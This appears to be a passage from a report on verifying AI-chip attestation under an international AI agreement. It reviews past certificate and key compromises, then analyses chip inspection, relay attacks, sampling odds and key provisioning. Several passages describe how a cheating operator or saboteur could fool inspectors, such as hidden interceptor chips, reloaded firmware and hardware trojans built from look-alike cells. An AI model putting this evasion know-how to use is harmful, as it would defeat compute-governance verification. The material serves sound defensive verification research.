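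The intruder did not need to copy DigiNotar's private keys to do this. The company kept the keys in a hardware module, and staff had to activate them with smartcards. But some servers had been signing revocation lists automatically, which showed that their keys were active and possibly open to abuse. A chip factory that certifies thousands of devices a day probably has to leave a signing key active too.

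Much of what the investigators learned about the victims came from online checking. When a browser checked with DigiNotar's server that the Google certificate was still valid, the server recorded the request, and these records contained 298,140 different internet addresses. DigiNotar had seen requests from Iran about false certificates by 28 July, a month before the public knew. An offline check sends the issuer no request, so verifiers would have to keep their own records and compare them with one another to get a similar warning.

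Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the Dutch government withdrew its trust. The company went bankrupt in September 2011, according to xyrm's *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch government* (2012), a blog summary.

### Estonian identity cards

The chip in an Estonian identity card holds two private keys, one for logging in to online services and one for legally binding signatures. Estonia's contract with the manufacturer, Gemalto, required each chip to generate its own keys and never release the private ones. But Gemalto also set up the machines that the police used to update cards, which let it generate keys outside the chip.

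*Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) describes how this came out. Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, collected certificates from a public repository and found that some cards belonging to different people had the same key. The matches suggested that a machine outside the cards had copied the same key into more than one of them. People whose cards shared a key could impersonate each other.

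Matching keys exposed only a few cards, so the Estonian company Cybernetica and researchers from the university looked for statistical patterns to find the rest. The cards used RSA, in which a public key is the product of two large prime numbers. Different chips and programs choose their primes in slightly different ways, which can leave traces in the product. The analysis identified 74,581 cards with keys made outside the chip, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*. Cybernetica's Arne Ansper called the chance that the cards had made those keys themselves "microscopic".

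Certificates revealed the practice in this case, but only when researchers compared a great many of them. Any single card would have passed a check. The statistical method probably wouldn't work on H100 keys, because they use elliptic curves. Calculating an elliptic-curve public key hides almost any pattern in the private key, so researchers could look only for accidental duplicates.

The Estonian police did not know that their own machines were making keys outside the cards. Ansper suspected that Gemalto did this to save time, since a chip can take minutes or longer to generate an RSA key and people were waiting for their cards. Gemalto seems to have stopped the practice after 2014. The authorities found no sign that anyone had stolen or misused the keys, but Postimees quotes Ansper as unsure whether any investigation could determine whether someone had.

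Parsovs reported the problem to Estonia's information security authority in February 2017, and the authority disclosed it in May 2018. In the meantime, the authority checked the finding and dealt with a separate flaw in newer cards. By the time of the announcement, only about 12,500 of the affected cards were still in use.

Gemalto denied any violation. In September 2018 the police sued it for €152 million, according to ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*. Gemalto said it had been negotiating a settlement in good faith and regretted that the police had broken off the talks. The two sides settled in 2021 for €2.2 million, according to the University of Tartu's *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2022). That is 1.4% of the claim, or about €30 per affected card.

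### Secrets stolen from the supplier

The US security company RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a constantly changing login code. A token calculates each code from the time and a secret number called a seed. The customer's login server holds the same seed, so it can calculate the same code and compare the two. Only the token and the server need the seed, so the system works even if RSA keeps no copy.

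RSA apparently kept copies of the secret seeds that its login tokens used to generate codes. Enterprise Systems Journal (2011) reported that in March 2011 attackers stole an internal database believed to link the tokens' serial numbers to their seeds. Anyone with a token's seed could build a clone that produced the same codes, and a login server would accept them.

*The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011), which the computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote before the details were known, explains why such a database is an obvious target. However well a manufacturer generates its secrets, it must record which secret belongs to which token until the customer has both. Bellovin also wondered whether RSA stored backup copies for customers, which would have helped those who lost their own database but seriously risked confidentiality. A maker of AI chips has no comparable service to offer, because only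 the chip needs the private key.

RSA discovered the attack while it was happening and announced it on 17 March. RSA's *Open Letter* told customers that the stolen information did not enable a successful direct attack on them, though it might help in a broader one. Eleven weeks later, RSA confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin (IT Pro, *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks*, 2011). It then offered to replace some customers' tokens. Infosecurity Magazine put the cost of replacements and extra monitoring at $66 million.

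The damage may have been limited. RSA's chairman told the US Congress that the company knew of only one attack that had used the stolen data, and that the target had reported it as unsuccessful (Coviello, 2011, *Written Testimony*). News reports at the time named two more defence contractors as targets and suggested that attackers had used cloned tokens against one of them. Customers couldn't independently tell which account was right because they didn't know what RSA had stored.

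Gemalto, the manufacturer in the Estonian case, was also the world's largest maker of SIM cards. Each SIM contains a secret key that the mobile operator also needs, so the supplier sends the operator a copy. On a 2G network, an eavesdropper with the key could decrypt the phone's calls.

In February 2015 the news site The Intercept reported that US and British intelligence agencies had hacked Gemalto in 2010 and 2011 (summarised in Mok, 2015, *Gemalto hacking shows that NSA and GCHQ are not shy about targeting*). The evidence came from documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to DW's *Gemalto admits it NSA/GCHQ hack* (2015). Without that leak, Gemalto's customers might never have heard of the hack.

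Gemalto replied within a week. It accepted that the operation had probably happened and linked it to two sophisticated intrusions it had noticed in 2010 without identifying the attackers (Gemalto, 2015). But it said the intrusions had reached only its office networks, where it did not store SIM keys, and could not have led to a massive theft of keys. It argued that the agencies had mostly intercepted keys on their way to operators. Of 1,719 key exchanges listed in one leaked document, only 38 came from SIM suppliers. Gemalto had also never sold cards to the Somali operator that reportedly lost 300,000 keys.

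The leaked figures support Gemalto's argument about interception. Its claim that nobody got further into its network is harder to assess, because the company relied on its records of attacks it had detected, which wouldn't include a more skilful intrusion. Gemalto said that state agencies working together have far greater resources than ordinary hackers. An honest chipmaker facing the same agencies might deny having lost any keys and be mistaken.

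### Crypto AG

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines, mainly to governments. The agencies rigged the machines so that they could read the messages of those who used them. The National Security Archive, a US research group that publishes declassified documents, says the machines went to more than 100 countries over more than half a century.

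Crypto AG's machines had no certificates to check. A customer could have confirmed that a machine came from Crypto AG and that it encrypted and decrypted correctly, and still missed the weakness, because it was in the design. A chipmaker that rigged the circuit that generates a key would create the same kind of weakness.

The details became public in February 2020, when reporters obtained a classified CIA history of the operation. NPR interviewed one of them, Greg Miller of the Washington Post, whose German partners had a similar account from the BND. But Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, wrote that security specialists had long known about the weakened machines and that only the details were new. The company had kept selling encryption equipment to governments despite this long-standing suspicion.

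Switzerland's reputation for neutrality presumably helped Crypto AG sell its machines. Yet a Swiss intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it exported machines with breakable encryption, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, a parliamentary oversight committee. The service let the exports continue and collected technical details and customer lists so that it could read the messages too. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English account of the committee's findings, adds that the service failed to tell the responsible minister.

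The exposure led to little punishment. Swissinfo found hardly any official reaction abroad, and noted that the countries whose messages had been read were especially quiet, because complaining would have meant admitting their own negligence. A state that discovered it had relied on false reports from AI chips could stay quiet for the same reason.

### When the suspicion may be wrong

Customers can also suspect an issuer that has done nothing wrong. For example, the NSA supplied numbers, called seeds, for the US government's standard elliptic curves, and a hash of each seed determined the shape of a curve. The hash was supposed to prevent anyone from designing a curve with a hidden weakness. But if the NSA had secretly known of a weakness that affects one curve in a million, it could have found a weak curve by trying about a million seeds. The standard dates from 2000, and the agency never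 showed where the seeds had come from.

Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had worked out the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds in under half an hour. Earlier searchers had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Anthropic found that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

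The NSA's innocent explanation for the seeds took years to emerge, and it is convincing because an outsider could reproduce them. An honest chipmaker couldn't prove its innocence this way, because a well-made device key comes from random noise that nobody can reproduce. Publishing the key's seed would also reveal the private key.

NVIDIA faced a similar accusation over the H20, a less powerful chip that it designed for China to comply with US export rules. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited calls in the United States for tracking features in exported chips. Senators had introduced one such proposal, the Chip Security Act, that May. It would have required a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad.

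NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off switches. It argued that hidden controls would help hackers and destroy trust in American technology, which is essentially the reputation argument. The regulator had published no technical evidence, and China had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards domestic chips. But the regulator's concern about US pressure didn't depend on finding hidden controls in the H20, because lawmakers who can require a location feature in the next chip could require other features too, even if NVIDIA objected.

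Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. NVIDIA therefore lost sales over an unproven accusation, which weakens the case for relying on its reputation to keep it honest. The threat of losing sales deters a company from cheating only to the extent that cheating makes the loss more likely. Suppose a chipmaker earns $10 billion a year in a rival country and has a 50% chance of losing that market to suspicion even if it never cheats. If cheating raises the chance to 55%, the expected cost of cheating is only $500 million a year.

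### How much a reputation protects

In the five older cases, the harm to the issuer had little to do with how badly it had behaved.

| Issuer | How long before the public learned | What revealed it | Known consequence for the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 7 weeks | An extra check in Chrome | Bankruptcy |
| Gemalto, Estonian cards | More than 3 years | Matching public keys | €2.2 million settlement |
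| RSA | Probably weeks | RSA's own announcement | $66 million in costs |
| Gemalto, SIM cards | About 4 years | Leaked NSA documents | No penalty on record |
| Crypto AG | Decades | Leaked CIA history | Little official reaction |

DigiNotar suffered most, although it was the victim of a break-in. Browser makers could stop trusting it because website owners could buy certificates from someone else. An inspectorate would find it much harder to stop trusting NVIDIA, since every H100 already installed depends on NVIDIA's root key. The agreement might have to stop relying on attestation until operators had replaced their chips.

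Fear for its reputation can also encourage a company to keep quiet about a breach. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. It made no public announcement, and the Google certificate kept working for another four weeks. RSA did warn its customers quickly, but a company that expects disclosure to ruin it is more tempted to stay silent.

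How far a verifier can rely on a maker's reputation depends on whether it fears that the maker will cheat, be coerced or be robbed. Reputation works best against a maker that would cheat for its own benefit, provided that someone is likely to notice and the company cares about future sales. Gemalto broke its contract in Estonia, perhaps only to save time, in a way that its customer couldn't see. Crypto AG's owners valued the messages they could read more than the profits from the machines, so the threat of losing customers deterred them less.

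A coerced maker acts on a government's orders. None of the five older cases is a clear example, though a secrecy order could keep such a case hidden. The company would have to weigh a guaranteed penalty for refusing against the business it might lose years later for complying. If the government also promised to keep the arrangement secret and cover any losses, concern for its reputation might not be enough to make the company refuse.

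When a company is robbed, as DigiNotar and RSA were, it hasn't chosen to misuse its keys, so concern for its reputation can't deter the misuse. That concern gives the company a reason to spend more on security, but it can't ensure that the security will keep out a foreign intelligence agency. Nor does it deter a thief who has copied a database of keys, since the thief loses nothing when the company's reputation suffers.

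For a regulator supervising companies in its own country, reputation is probably an adequate safeguard against a dishonest chipmaker, because the regulator can use the law to demand records, question employees and take the chipmaker to court. It would need to inspect as well as ask, since the Estonian police missed the problem for years despite having a contract and the machines in their own offices. The regulator also has less to fear from coercion, because the government most able to pressure the chipmaker is its own, but theft would remain a risk.

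Allies can reasonably rely on reputation in ordinary trade, where a breach would cost money and they could expect help fixing it. They should be more careful when the other government would gain from deceiving them. The National Security Archive describes the Crypto AG operation as spying on friends and foes alike. An ally checking compliance with a limit on military AI would want evidence that didn't depend on the chipmaker's reputation.

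Between rival states, reputation isn't an adequate safeguard against any of the three. The chipmaker's government has a motive to cheat and the power to compel the company, while the rival's agencies may be trying to steal the same keys. Diplomatic assurances wouldn't add much, because the person giving them may not know the truth. After 1993, the responsible Swiss minister could have vouched for Crypto AG in good faith while Switzerland's intelligence service knew the assurance was false.

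## What can physical inspection settle?

Rival states that can't rely on the chipmaker's reputation could let each other's inspectors examine the chips. An inspector in the data centre can check whether a key on the verifier's list belongs to a chip in the building. A laboratory that takes chips apart can look for hidden circuits. Neither method can show whether somebody has a copy of a key, because copying leaves no mark on the chip, and neither will find chips at a site that inspectors never visit.

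### Making one particular chip answer

In the simplest inspection, the verifier picks a public key from its enrolment list and asks the operator to show an inspector the chip with the matching private key. The inspector connects a laptop, sends a fresh nonce and checks the signature on the reply. An extra key has no matching chip, so the operator should have nothing to show.

But the server between the laptop and the GPU can relay the nonce to another computer. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) named this the cuckoo attack and described it for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in ordinary PCs. A TPM's certificate shows that a key belongs to some genuine TPM, but not which computer that TPM is in.

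Timing the reply doesn't expose the relay. Parno noted that TPMs at the time took half a second or more to identify themselves, long enough for light to circle the Earth almost four times. To tell a GPU in the rack from a computer 100 metres away, an inspector would have to detect a delay of about a microsecond, and signing times probably vary by more than that.

Parno showed that unplugging the network cable isn't enough. An attacker who has extracted the private key from one TPM can load it onto the user's own computer, along with its certificate and a list of approved measurements. Software on that computer can then answer every challenge without a network. An operator with extra keys can do the same without extracting anything, because the chipmaker supplied the keys as files. The program that signs with them could be running on the main processor of the server the inspector is looking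 at.

The inspector therefore has to isolate the GPU from the server as well as from the network. The operator would shut down the server and remove the GPU. The inspector would then connect it to the inspectorate's own test machine, inside a box that blocks radio signals. The test machine holds no device keys and has no other connections, so any valid signature must come from the board that holds the GPU. The inspectorate should supply the test machine because, as Fink (2017) points out in *Catching the Cuckoo*, the user also has to trust whatever device sends the challenge and checks the result.

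This comes close to the solution that Parno considered most secure, a dedicated connection straight to the security chip. Parno doubted that PC makers would agree to add one, but an inspector can get much the same effect by removing the GPU. Some H100s are plug-in cards, which are easier to remove. Others share a board with seven more, and testing those might require a machine the size of a server.

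A determined operator could still solder a small hidden chip onto a spare GPU's board and wire it to intercept challenges. Whenever the inspectorate picked an extra key, the operator would load that key into the small chip and put the altered board in the right rack. The GPU would pass a timed calculation because it is real. The operator could reuse the same board for every visit if it had enough notice to prepare the board. Inspectors would need to arrive soon after announcing their choice and compare the board with one they knew to be unaltered, by X-ray if necessary.

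Inspectors wouldn't have to repeat the whole procedure at every visit if they sealed the board afterwards. Arms inspectors already have seals for similar purposes. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes several, including tags that contain reflective particles. The particles settle in a random pattern, so someone who breaks the seal can't make a matching replacement.

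### How many chips to visit

Suppose the verifier has enrolled 10,000 keys and inspectors can test 300 of them. At an hour per test, three inspectors working in parallel would need about two and a half working weeks. If they choose the keys at random, the odds are the same as for finding chips missing from a production list. The inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one extra key if there are 100, and about a 26% chance if there are 10.

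| What the operator has | Chance that 300 visits expose it | Visits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 extra keys | 95% | About 295 |
| 10 extra keys | 26% | About 2,590 |
| 1 extra key | 3% | 9,500 |
| Copies of any number of real chips' keys | 0% | No number is enough |

The 26% chance of finding an extra key is less worrying because 10 extra keys free only 10 chips. At 10^15 operations a second each, those chips would take more than three years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. If inspectors checked a new random sample of 300 keys each year, they would have about a 60% chance of finding an extra key within three years. A cheat with 100 extra keys could reach the limit in 116 days at full speed, so to catch that, inspectors need to complete their visits within a few months of enrolment.

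Longer lists require more visits. If a state had enrolled a million keys and 100 of them were extra, 300 visits would have only a 3% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, inspectors would again have to visit about 3% of the list, or roughly 30,000 chips. The 100 extra keys free the same amount of computing however long the list is, so a state with many chips could hide a fraud of a given size more easily than a state with few.

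These figures also assume that the inspectors ask for particular keys. If they only counted working GPUs, the operator could bring its 100 diverted chips back for the day. Those chips would fail if inspectors asked for the extra keys, because they would respond with their own keys, which aren't on the verifier's list. The operator might instead claim that the chosen chip had recently failed. One real failure is plausible, but inspectors should count every chip that the operator can't produce, working or broken, as missing until they have an explanation they can check.

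Presence tests can't detect copies of keys, because every key the inspectors choose leads to a real GPU that signs correctly. Even testing all 10,000 keys wouldn't show whether anyone else can sign with them.

Inspectors might catch the operator using the copies, but only with luck. In the earlier example, the operator runs forbidden firmware on its chips while a program signs false reports. An inspector who could challenge one of those GPUs directly, while it was still running, would get a truthful report of the forbidden firmware. But moving a GPU to a test machine cuts its power, and it restarts with whatever firmware the operator has left on the board. Even if the inspectors could connect without restarting it, the operator could reload the approved firmware while they were still at the gate.

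### Circuits that nobody declared

The presence test also assumes that a genuine chip reports accurately. A chipmaker, or someone at its factory, could build in a circuit that leaks the device key, for instance by slightly varying the chip's power use. A different circuit could make the chip report approved hashes whatever firmware it was running. Either chip would pass every test described so far, since it would hold the right key and be in the right place. Someone would have to examine the silicon to find the circuit.

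A modern chip has a layer of transistors with many layers of wiring on top, up to 100 layers in total. The established way to inspect one is to open the package, strip the layers away one at a time and photograph each with a scanning electron microscope. Analysts then compare the photographs with the layout, the detailed drawing from which the factory made the chip. Chip companies already strip and photograph chips this way to investigate faults and gather evidence in patent disputes.

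*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such a comparison works on four chips whose smallest features ranged from 90 down to 28 nanometres (nm). Designers assemble chips like these from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. The researchers couldn't alter the finished chips, so one of them altered the layouts instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The rest of the team then had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

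For each chip, the team ground away the package from the back, dissolved the remaining silicon and photographed the bottom layer, where the cells are. Software joined thousands of photographs into one image, lined it up with the layout and compared the two cell by cell. Each layout had four cells added in places that should have been empty and six replaced by cells of another type. In all, there were 40 changes among 3.4 million cells.

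| Smallest feature | Area examined | Changes found | False alarms | Time to photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.1 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 1.8 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 1.1 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1.0 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where the software caught only half of the replacements. It also raised 517 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 was real. Dust or debris caused many of the false alarms. On the finest chip, a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells.

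An H100 would be much harder to inspect. Its main piece of silicon covers 814 mm², and TSMC makes it with a far finer process than any in the study. Even at the 28 nm chip's rates, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph that area once, and the software would raise some 300,000 false alarms. Examining only the part that holds the keys and signs reports would be more realistic. If that part covered 1 mm², photographing it at the same speed would take about a day and a half.

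### Cells that look the same

In 2023, it seemed possible that sharper photographs would have caught the last three changes. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reexamined the same photographs to find out. For each type of cell, they combined the visible patterns of vias, which are small vertical connectors, from up to 50 examples to reduce the effect of dust and noise in any one photograph. They then checked whether each cell on the chip matched its supposed type better than any other type.

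Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the earlier team had missed. On the 28 nm chip, it also cut false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91, but on the 65 nm chip it raised more than 5,000 because the software misclassified bright spots as vias.

The changes in the original test were random, but a capable saboteur would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of vias that didn't match. A pair with 12 of 16 vias matching, for example, scored 0.25, and a pair with identical via patterns scored 0.

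The researchers found five such pairs at 28 nm and one each at 40 and 90 nm. At 65 nm, the closest pairs were nearly identical. Most of the closest pairs were opposites, meaning one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0, but their vias are in the same places, so sharper photographs of the vias can't tell them apart. The average score was also lower at 28 nm than on the older chips, and the researchers expect finer processes to be worse.

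To show what a saboteur could do with these pairs, the researchers swapped two cells in the 28 nm version of a small open-source processor's design. The processor normally checks whether a program may read protected memory, but after the swap the check always passed. They didn't manufacture the altered processor, but they confirmed that the photographs wouldn't have revealed the change. A similar change in a chip's security processor could let ordinary software read secret keys or skip the check on firmware signatures.

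A designer can prevent this trick by leaving out the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, so that any attempt to swap one in would stand out. When Dorschel and colleagues did this, the 28 nm processor's area increased by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. But the designer has to do this before manufacture, so it can't help with existing chips. It also doesn't cover changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon, which can alter a transistor without moving any visible feature. Special microscope settings can reveal some of these changes, but using them across a whole chip would be extremely expensive.

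Neither study examined anything finer than 28 nm. The closest recent evidence for advanced chips comes from a 2025 contest on 7 nm layouts, reported in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. Four teams totaling 23 designers tried to leave no room for hidden circuits, and three attackers tried to insert some anyway. Even the best-defended layouts had some openings. This suggests that a verifier can't assume a tightly packed chip has no space for an added circuit. Because the contest involved no photographs, it doesn't show how often a microscope would find such a circuit.

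### Imaging a chip without destroying it

This process destroys the chip. It would be far better to check the chips that the operator will use, and two methods could in principle do that.

X-rays can produce a detailed three-dimensional image of a chip's layers, but imaging at the necessary resolution has so far required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a building. Inspectors would have to send every chip to one, and Flashbots set the method aside as too expensive to use widely.

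Infrared imaging is much cheaper. Infrared light passes through silicon but not metal, so a camera behind the chip can photograph the lowest layer of wiring. An inspector would only have to remove the cooler and anything else covering the back. The images are too coarse to show individual transistors, but they show which areas are densely packed and which are empty. A large hidden circuit would appear as logic where the design had none.

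Many hidden circuits might be large enough to see. A saboteur usually wants the circuit to stay dormant until it receives a secret signal, so that ordinary tests don't set it off. Flashbots estimates that recognising a specific 64-bit number takes more than 100 logic gates, or over 400 transistors. A circuit without such a trigger would be smaller, but it would always be active, so testing might expose it. Designers could also add self-checks to force a saboteur to make larger changes.

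Infrared wouldn't detect the two swapped cells in the 28 nm processor, though, because they replaced cells of the same size and hardly changed the density in that part of the chip. The method also needs a clear view of the back of the chip, which rules out some tamper-resistant coatings. An inspectorate might have to choose between being able to examine a chip and protecting it from tampering by the operator.

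### What to compare the chip with

Even with perfect photographs, inspectors who compared chips with one another could find only those that differed. If the chipmaker had put the same hidden circuit in every chip, the chips would all match. To detect that circuit, inspectors would need to compare the chips with a reference design they have reason to trust.

Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was free of hidden circuits, and so did Dorschel and colleagues. The assumption suits a company that designs its own chips and worries about a foreign factory. In an AI agreement, the designer may be the party under suspicion. NVIDIA could hand over a layout that contains a hidden circuit, and every H100 would match that layout.

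So the inspectors would have to trace the layout back to something people can read. Engineers first describe a chip's behaviour in code, which software turns into a list of connected logic gates and then into the layout. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses two ways to check these steps. Inspectors can use the photographs to reconstruct the circuit and compare it with the code, or they can run the design software again and see whether it produces the same layout. Rerunning the software takes a lot of computing power, since designing one modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may not give the same result twice. Either way, experts would have to check the code for deliberate weaknesses.

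Companies are reluctant to release any of this. A layout reveals details of the manufacturing process, which the factory protects with secrecy agreements, and the chip may contain parts NVIDIA licenses from other firms. According to Flashbots, the most advanced process whose design files are public is 130 nm, which is decades old.

Flashbots suggests giving a few outside experts confidential access to check that the secret layout was produced from the public list of gates, and that a photograph of a real chip matches the layout. A single honest expert could expose a fraud. Flashbots expects the factory to choose the experts, which limits how far others can trust them. Under a treaty, each state could name its own, but the chipmaker would then be showing its most valuable designs to people working for a rival government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that much of this material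 has reportedly been stolen already, which might make disclosure less harmful.

The states could limit the disclosure to the chip's security block. Some of these blocks, such as Caliptra, have public designs. But inspectors would also have to confirm that the block they checked does the chip's signing and isn't a decoy. They would probably also want to read the permanent boot code from the silicon, because that code takes the first measurements and could hide changes to itself. The same photographs could help settle whether the factory was able to inject the device key.

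### What a destroyed sample proves about the rest

Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample and must infer the state of the rest. The calculation is the same as for extra keys. If 100 chips in a fleet of 10,000 had a hidden circuit, inspectors would have to destroy about 295 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 in their sample. At $30,000 a chip, that would cost about $9 million, or 3% of what the operator paid for the fleet. If photographing 1 mm² of a chip takes 36 hours, one microscope would need more than a year to photograph that area on every chip in the sample.

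The laboratory also has to recognise the altered circuit. If it had a 50% chance of spotting the change in each altered chip, its chance of finding at least one among 300 chips would fall from 95% to 78%. This assumes that misses happen independently, for example because of dust on a photograph. If the saboteur had swapped two cells with identical patterns, the laboratory would miss the change every time, however many chips it destroyed.

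Sampling works better against circuits that every chip shares. A factory prints a chip's layers through stencils called masks, so a change to a mask affects every chip made with it. Inspectors could then find the change by destroying one chip, if they had a trustworthy reference to compare it with and the change was visible in the photographs. Altering only 100 chips would probably require separate masks, and it would be hard to keep secret. An engineer interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that many people at a manufacturer would normally learn of a change to a mask, because it needs several layers of approval.

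The same report suggests ways to speed up the laboratory work. Inspectors could expose a different layer in each of 100 chips instead of stripping 100 layers from one. They could also use microscopes with many beams, since some machines that make masks already have 260,000 beams. But the first method works only if the chips are alike. If only one of the 100 had a hidden circuit, the inspectors would probably expose the wrong layer of that chip and miss the circuit.

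If the chipmaker or operator chose which chips to destroy, it could leave out the altered ones, so the choice has to be random and come after the chips are finished. Once a chip is in pieces, it is hard to prove which chip a photograph came from, and Flashbots worries that someone could frame an honest manufacturer with a fake. Both states would want their own people in the laboratory.

### How arms inspectors choose their equipment

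Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with their instruments. They want to measure an object's radiation to check that it is a warhead. The country that owns it fears that the instrument will record secrets about how the warhead works, and the inspectors fear that the country has rigged the instrument to give the expected answer.

The United States and Russia have dealt with the owner's side of this by letting the inspected country examine the inspectors' equipment or a duplicate of it. According to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which handled the practical details of the START I treaty, the inspecting side had to hand over one of each item of its radiation equipment for the other side to buy or examine. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes the later rules under New START. Inspectors sent their equipment, or copies of it,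 30 days ahead. The host then had up to eight hours to examine and partly dismantle it with an inspector present.

Reassuring the inspectors is harder when the host controls the instrument. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed a procedure for this in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*. The host presents several identical copies of the instrument. The inspectors randomly pick one to use for the measurement and another to take home, where they can dismantle it completely. The host doesn't know either choice in advance, so if it rigs a copy, the inspectors might take that one home and find the tampering.

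MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, made this part of a longer process. Both countries design the instrument together, the host checks every copy, the inspectors choose one, and the two sides test it jointly. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reverses the roles. The inspectors supply *n* copies, the host may take apart all but two, and the remaining two are used for the measurements. With ten copies, a single rigged one would have an 80% chance of being among the eight the host dismantles.

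The Los Alamos version would suit AI chips. An operator that needed 10,000 chips could buy 10,300, and the inspectorate could pick 300 at random to study in its laboratory before any went into service. GPUs are also easier to transport than radiation detectors. MacArthur and colleagues argued in their first proposal that complexity matters less once inspectors can study a small item in their own laboratory for as long as they like. That argument was reasonable for a neutron counter but is doubtful for a chip with 80 billion transistors.

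Inspectors must also ensure afterwards that the copy in use stays identical to the one they examined. MacArthur and colleagues expected this to be difficult in a building that the host controls, far from the border. They wrote that random selection replaces limits on time and access with the need to keep track of each copy, without solving the problem of trusting the equipment. A warhead measurement may be over in a day, but a data centre runs its chips for years and technicians have to reach them for repairs, so inspectors would depend heavily on seals and cameras.

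Some arms-control researchers have tried to avoid complicated electronics. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that if electronics are used to hide secret measurements, both sides must check those electronics for hidden functions too. Its design scrambles the measurement physically, by passing the beam through a mask whose composition the inspectors don't know. AI inspectors can't avoid complicated electronics, because that is what they are inspecting, but they can keep their own devices simple. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that states jointly design basic sensors to monitor AI chips from outside, and regularly take apart a random sample of them.

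Random sampling relies on the chips being identical, but each AI chip has its own device key. If 300 randomly chosen chips have the right circuits, the other 10,000 probably do too, but inspecting the sample doesn't show who might know the other chips' keys.

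## What can be gained by watching keys being made or replaced?

Inspecting a sample of chips can't establish who knows the chips' keys, because every chip has a different one. Outsiders would have to watch every chip get its key, either during provisioning or when someone replaces the key later. This could keep extra keys off a verifier's list and make real keys much harder to copy. It wouldn't reveal a rigged circuit, and it comes too late for the millions of chips already in use.

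### What observers would have to see

Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes a provisioning room that illustrates what there is to watch. Titan is a small security chip in Google's servers that gets its identity at a subcontractor's testing and packaging plant. The room has a camera in every corner and a door that should open only in an emergency, and nobody is inside while it operates. Chips enter through one wall, and a machine presses each against a set of contacts, where another Titan chip, called the Scribe, runs the process. The new chip generates a secret from its own electrical noise, burns it into its fuses and derives a key pair from it. The Scribe never learns the secret, but it collects the public key and signs a record, which goes into a Google database.

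To rule out extra keys, observers would need to know that each public key came from a physical chip. A camera can show a chip going into the socket, but not whether the key sent over the cable belongs to that chip. The Caliptra specification from CHIPS Alliance (2024) warns that someone in the supply chain could impersonate the chip by submitting their own certificate request. Version 1.0 didn't fully prevent this, but version 2.0 added protection for the requests. Titan authenticates each record with a key built into the circuits of every chip of its type. That should stop an outsider, but whoever designed the circuits could know the key.

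Inspectors could avoid relying on such protections by bringing their own socket. After provisioning, they would give each chip the same presence test as in the data centre and record its public key on their own machine. The test would be much quicker at the factory, where the chips are still loose and arrive one at a time. A Caliptra block starts up and generates its certificates in under 200 milliseconds. If handling took 10 seconds a chip, one socket could test 10,000 chips in about 28 hours. Inspectors would also have to confirm that each package held a working GPU and not just a security block, perhaps with a short timed calculation.

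To catch secretly certified chips, observers would compare the number of certificates issued with the number of chips leaving the line. Suppose the signing equipment issues 400,000 certificates in a year, and observers count 399,900 chips leaving. The factory might say that the other 100 failed their final tests. Observers would therefore have to watch failed chips being destroyed and strike their keys from the list.

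These counts cover only the factories that observers know about. A chipmaker could certify a secret batch at another site, but those certificates would be useless if the verifier accepted only the keys its observers had recorded. Unless chips needed a licence to run, the secret batch could still be used to train a model at a hidden site, so inspectors would also have to count wafers and memory.

To rule out copies, observers would need to see that the private key is created on the chip and that nothing reads it out. In Caliptra 2.0, the chip can generate its 512-bit factory secret from its own noise source, or an outside machine can generate the secret and load it onto the chip. Observers who recorded the tester's commands could see which method the factory requested, because the on-chip method starts with a particular signal.

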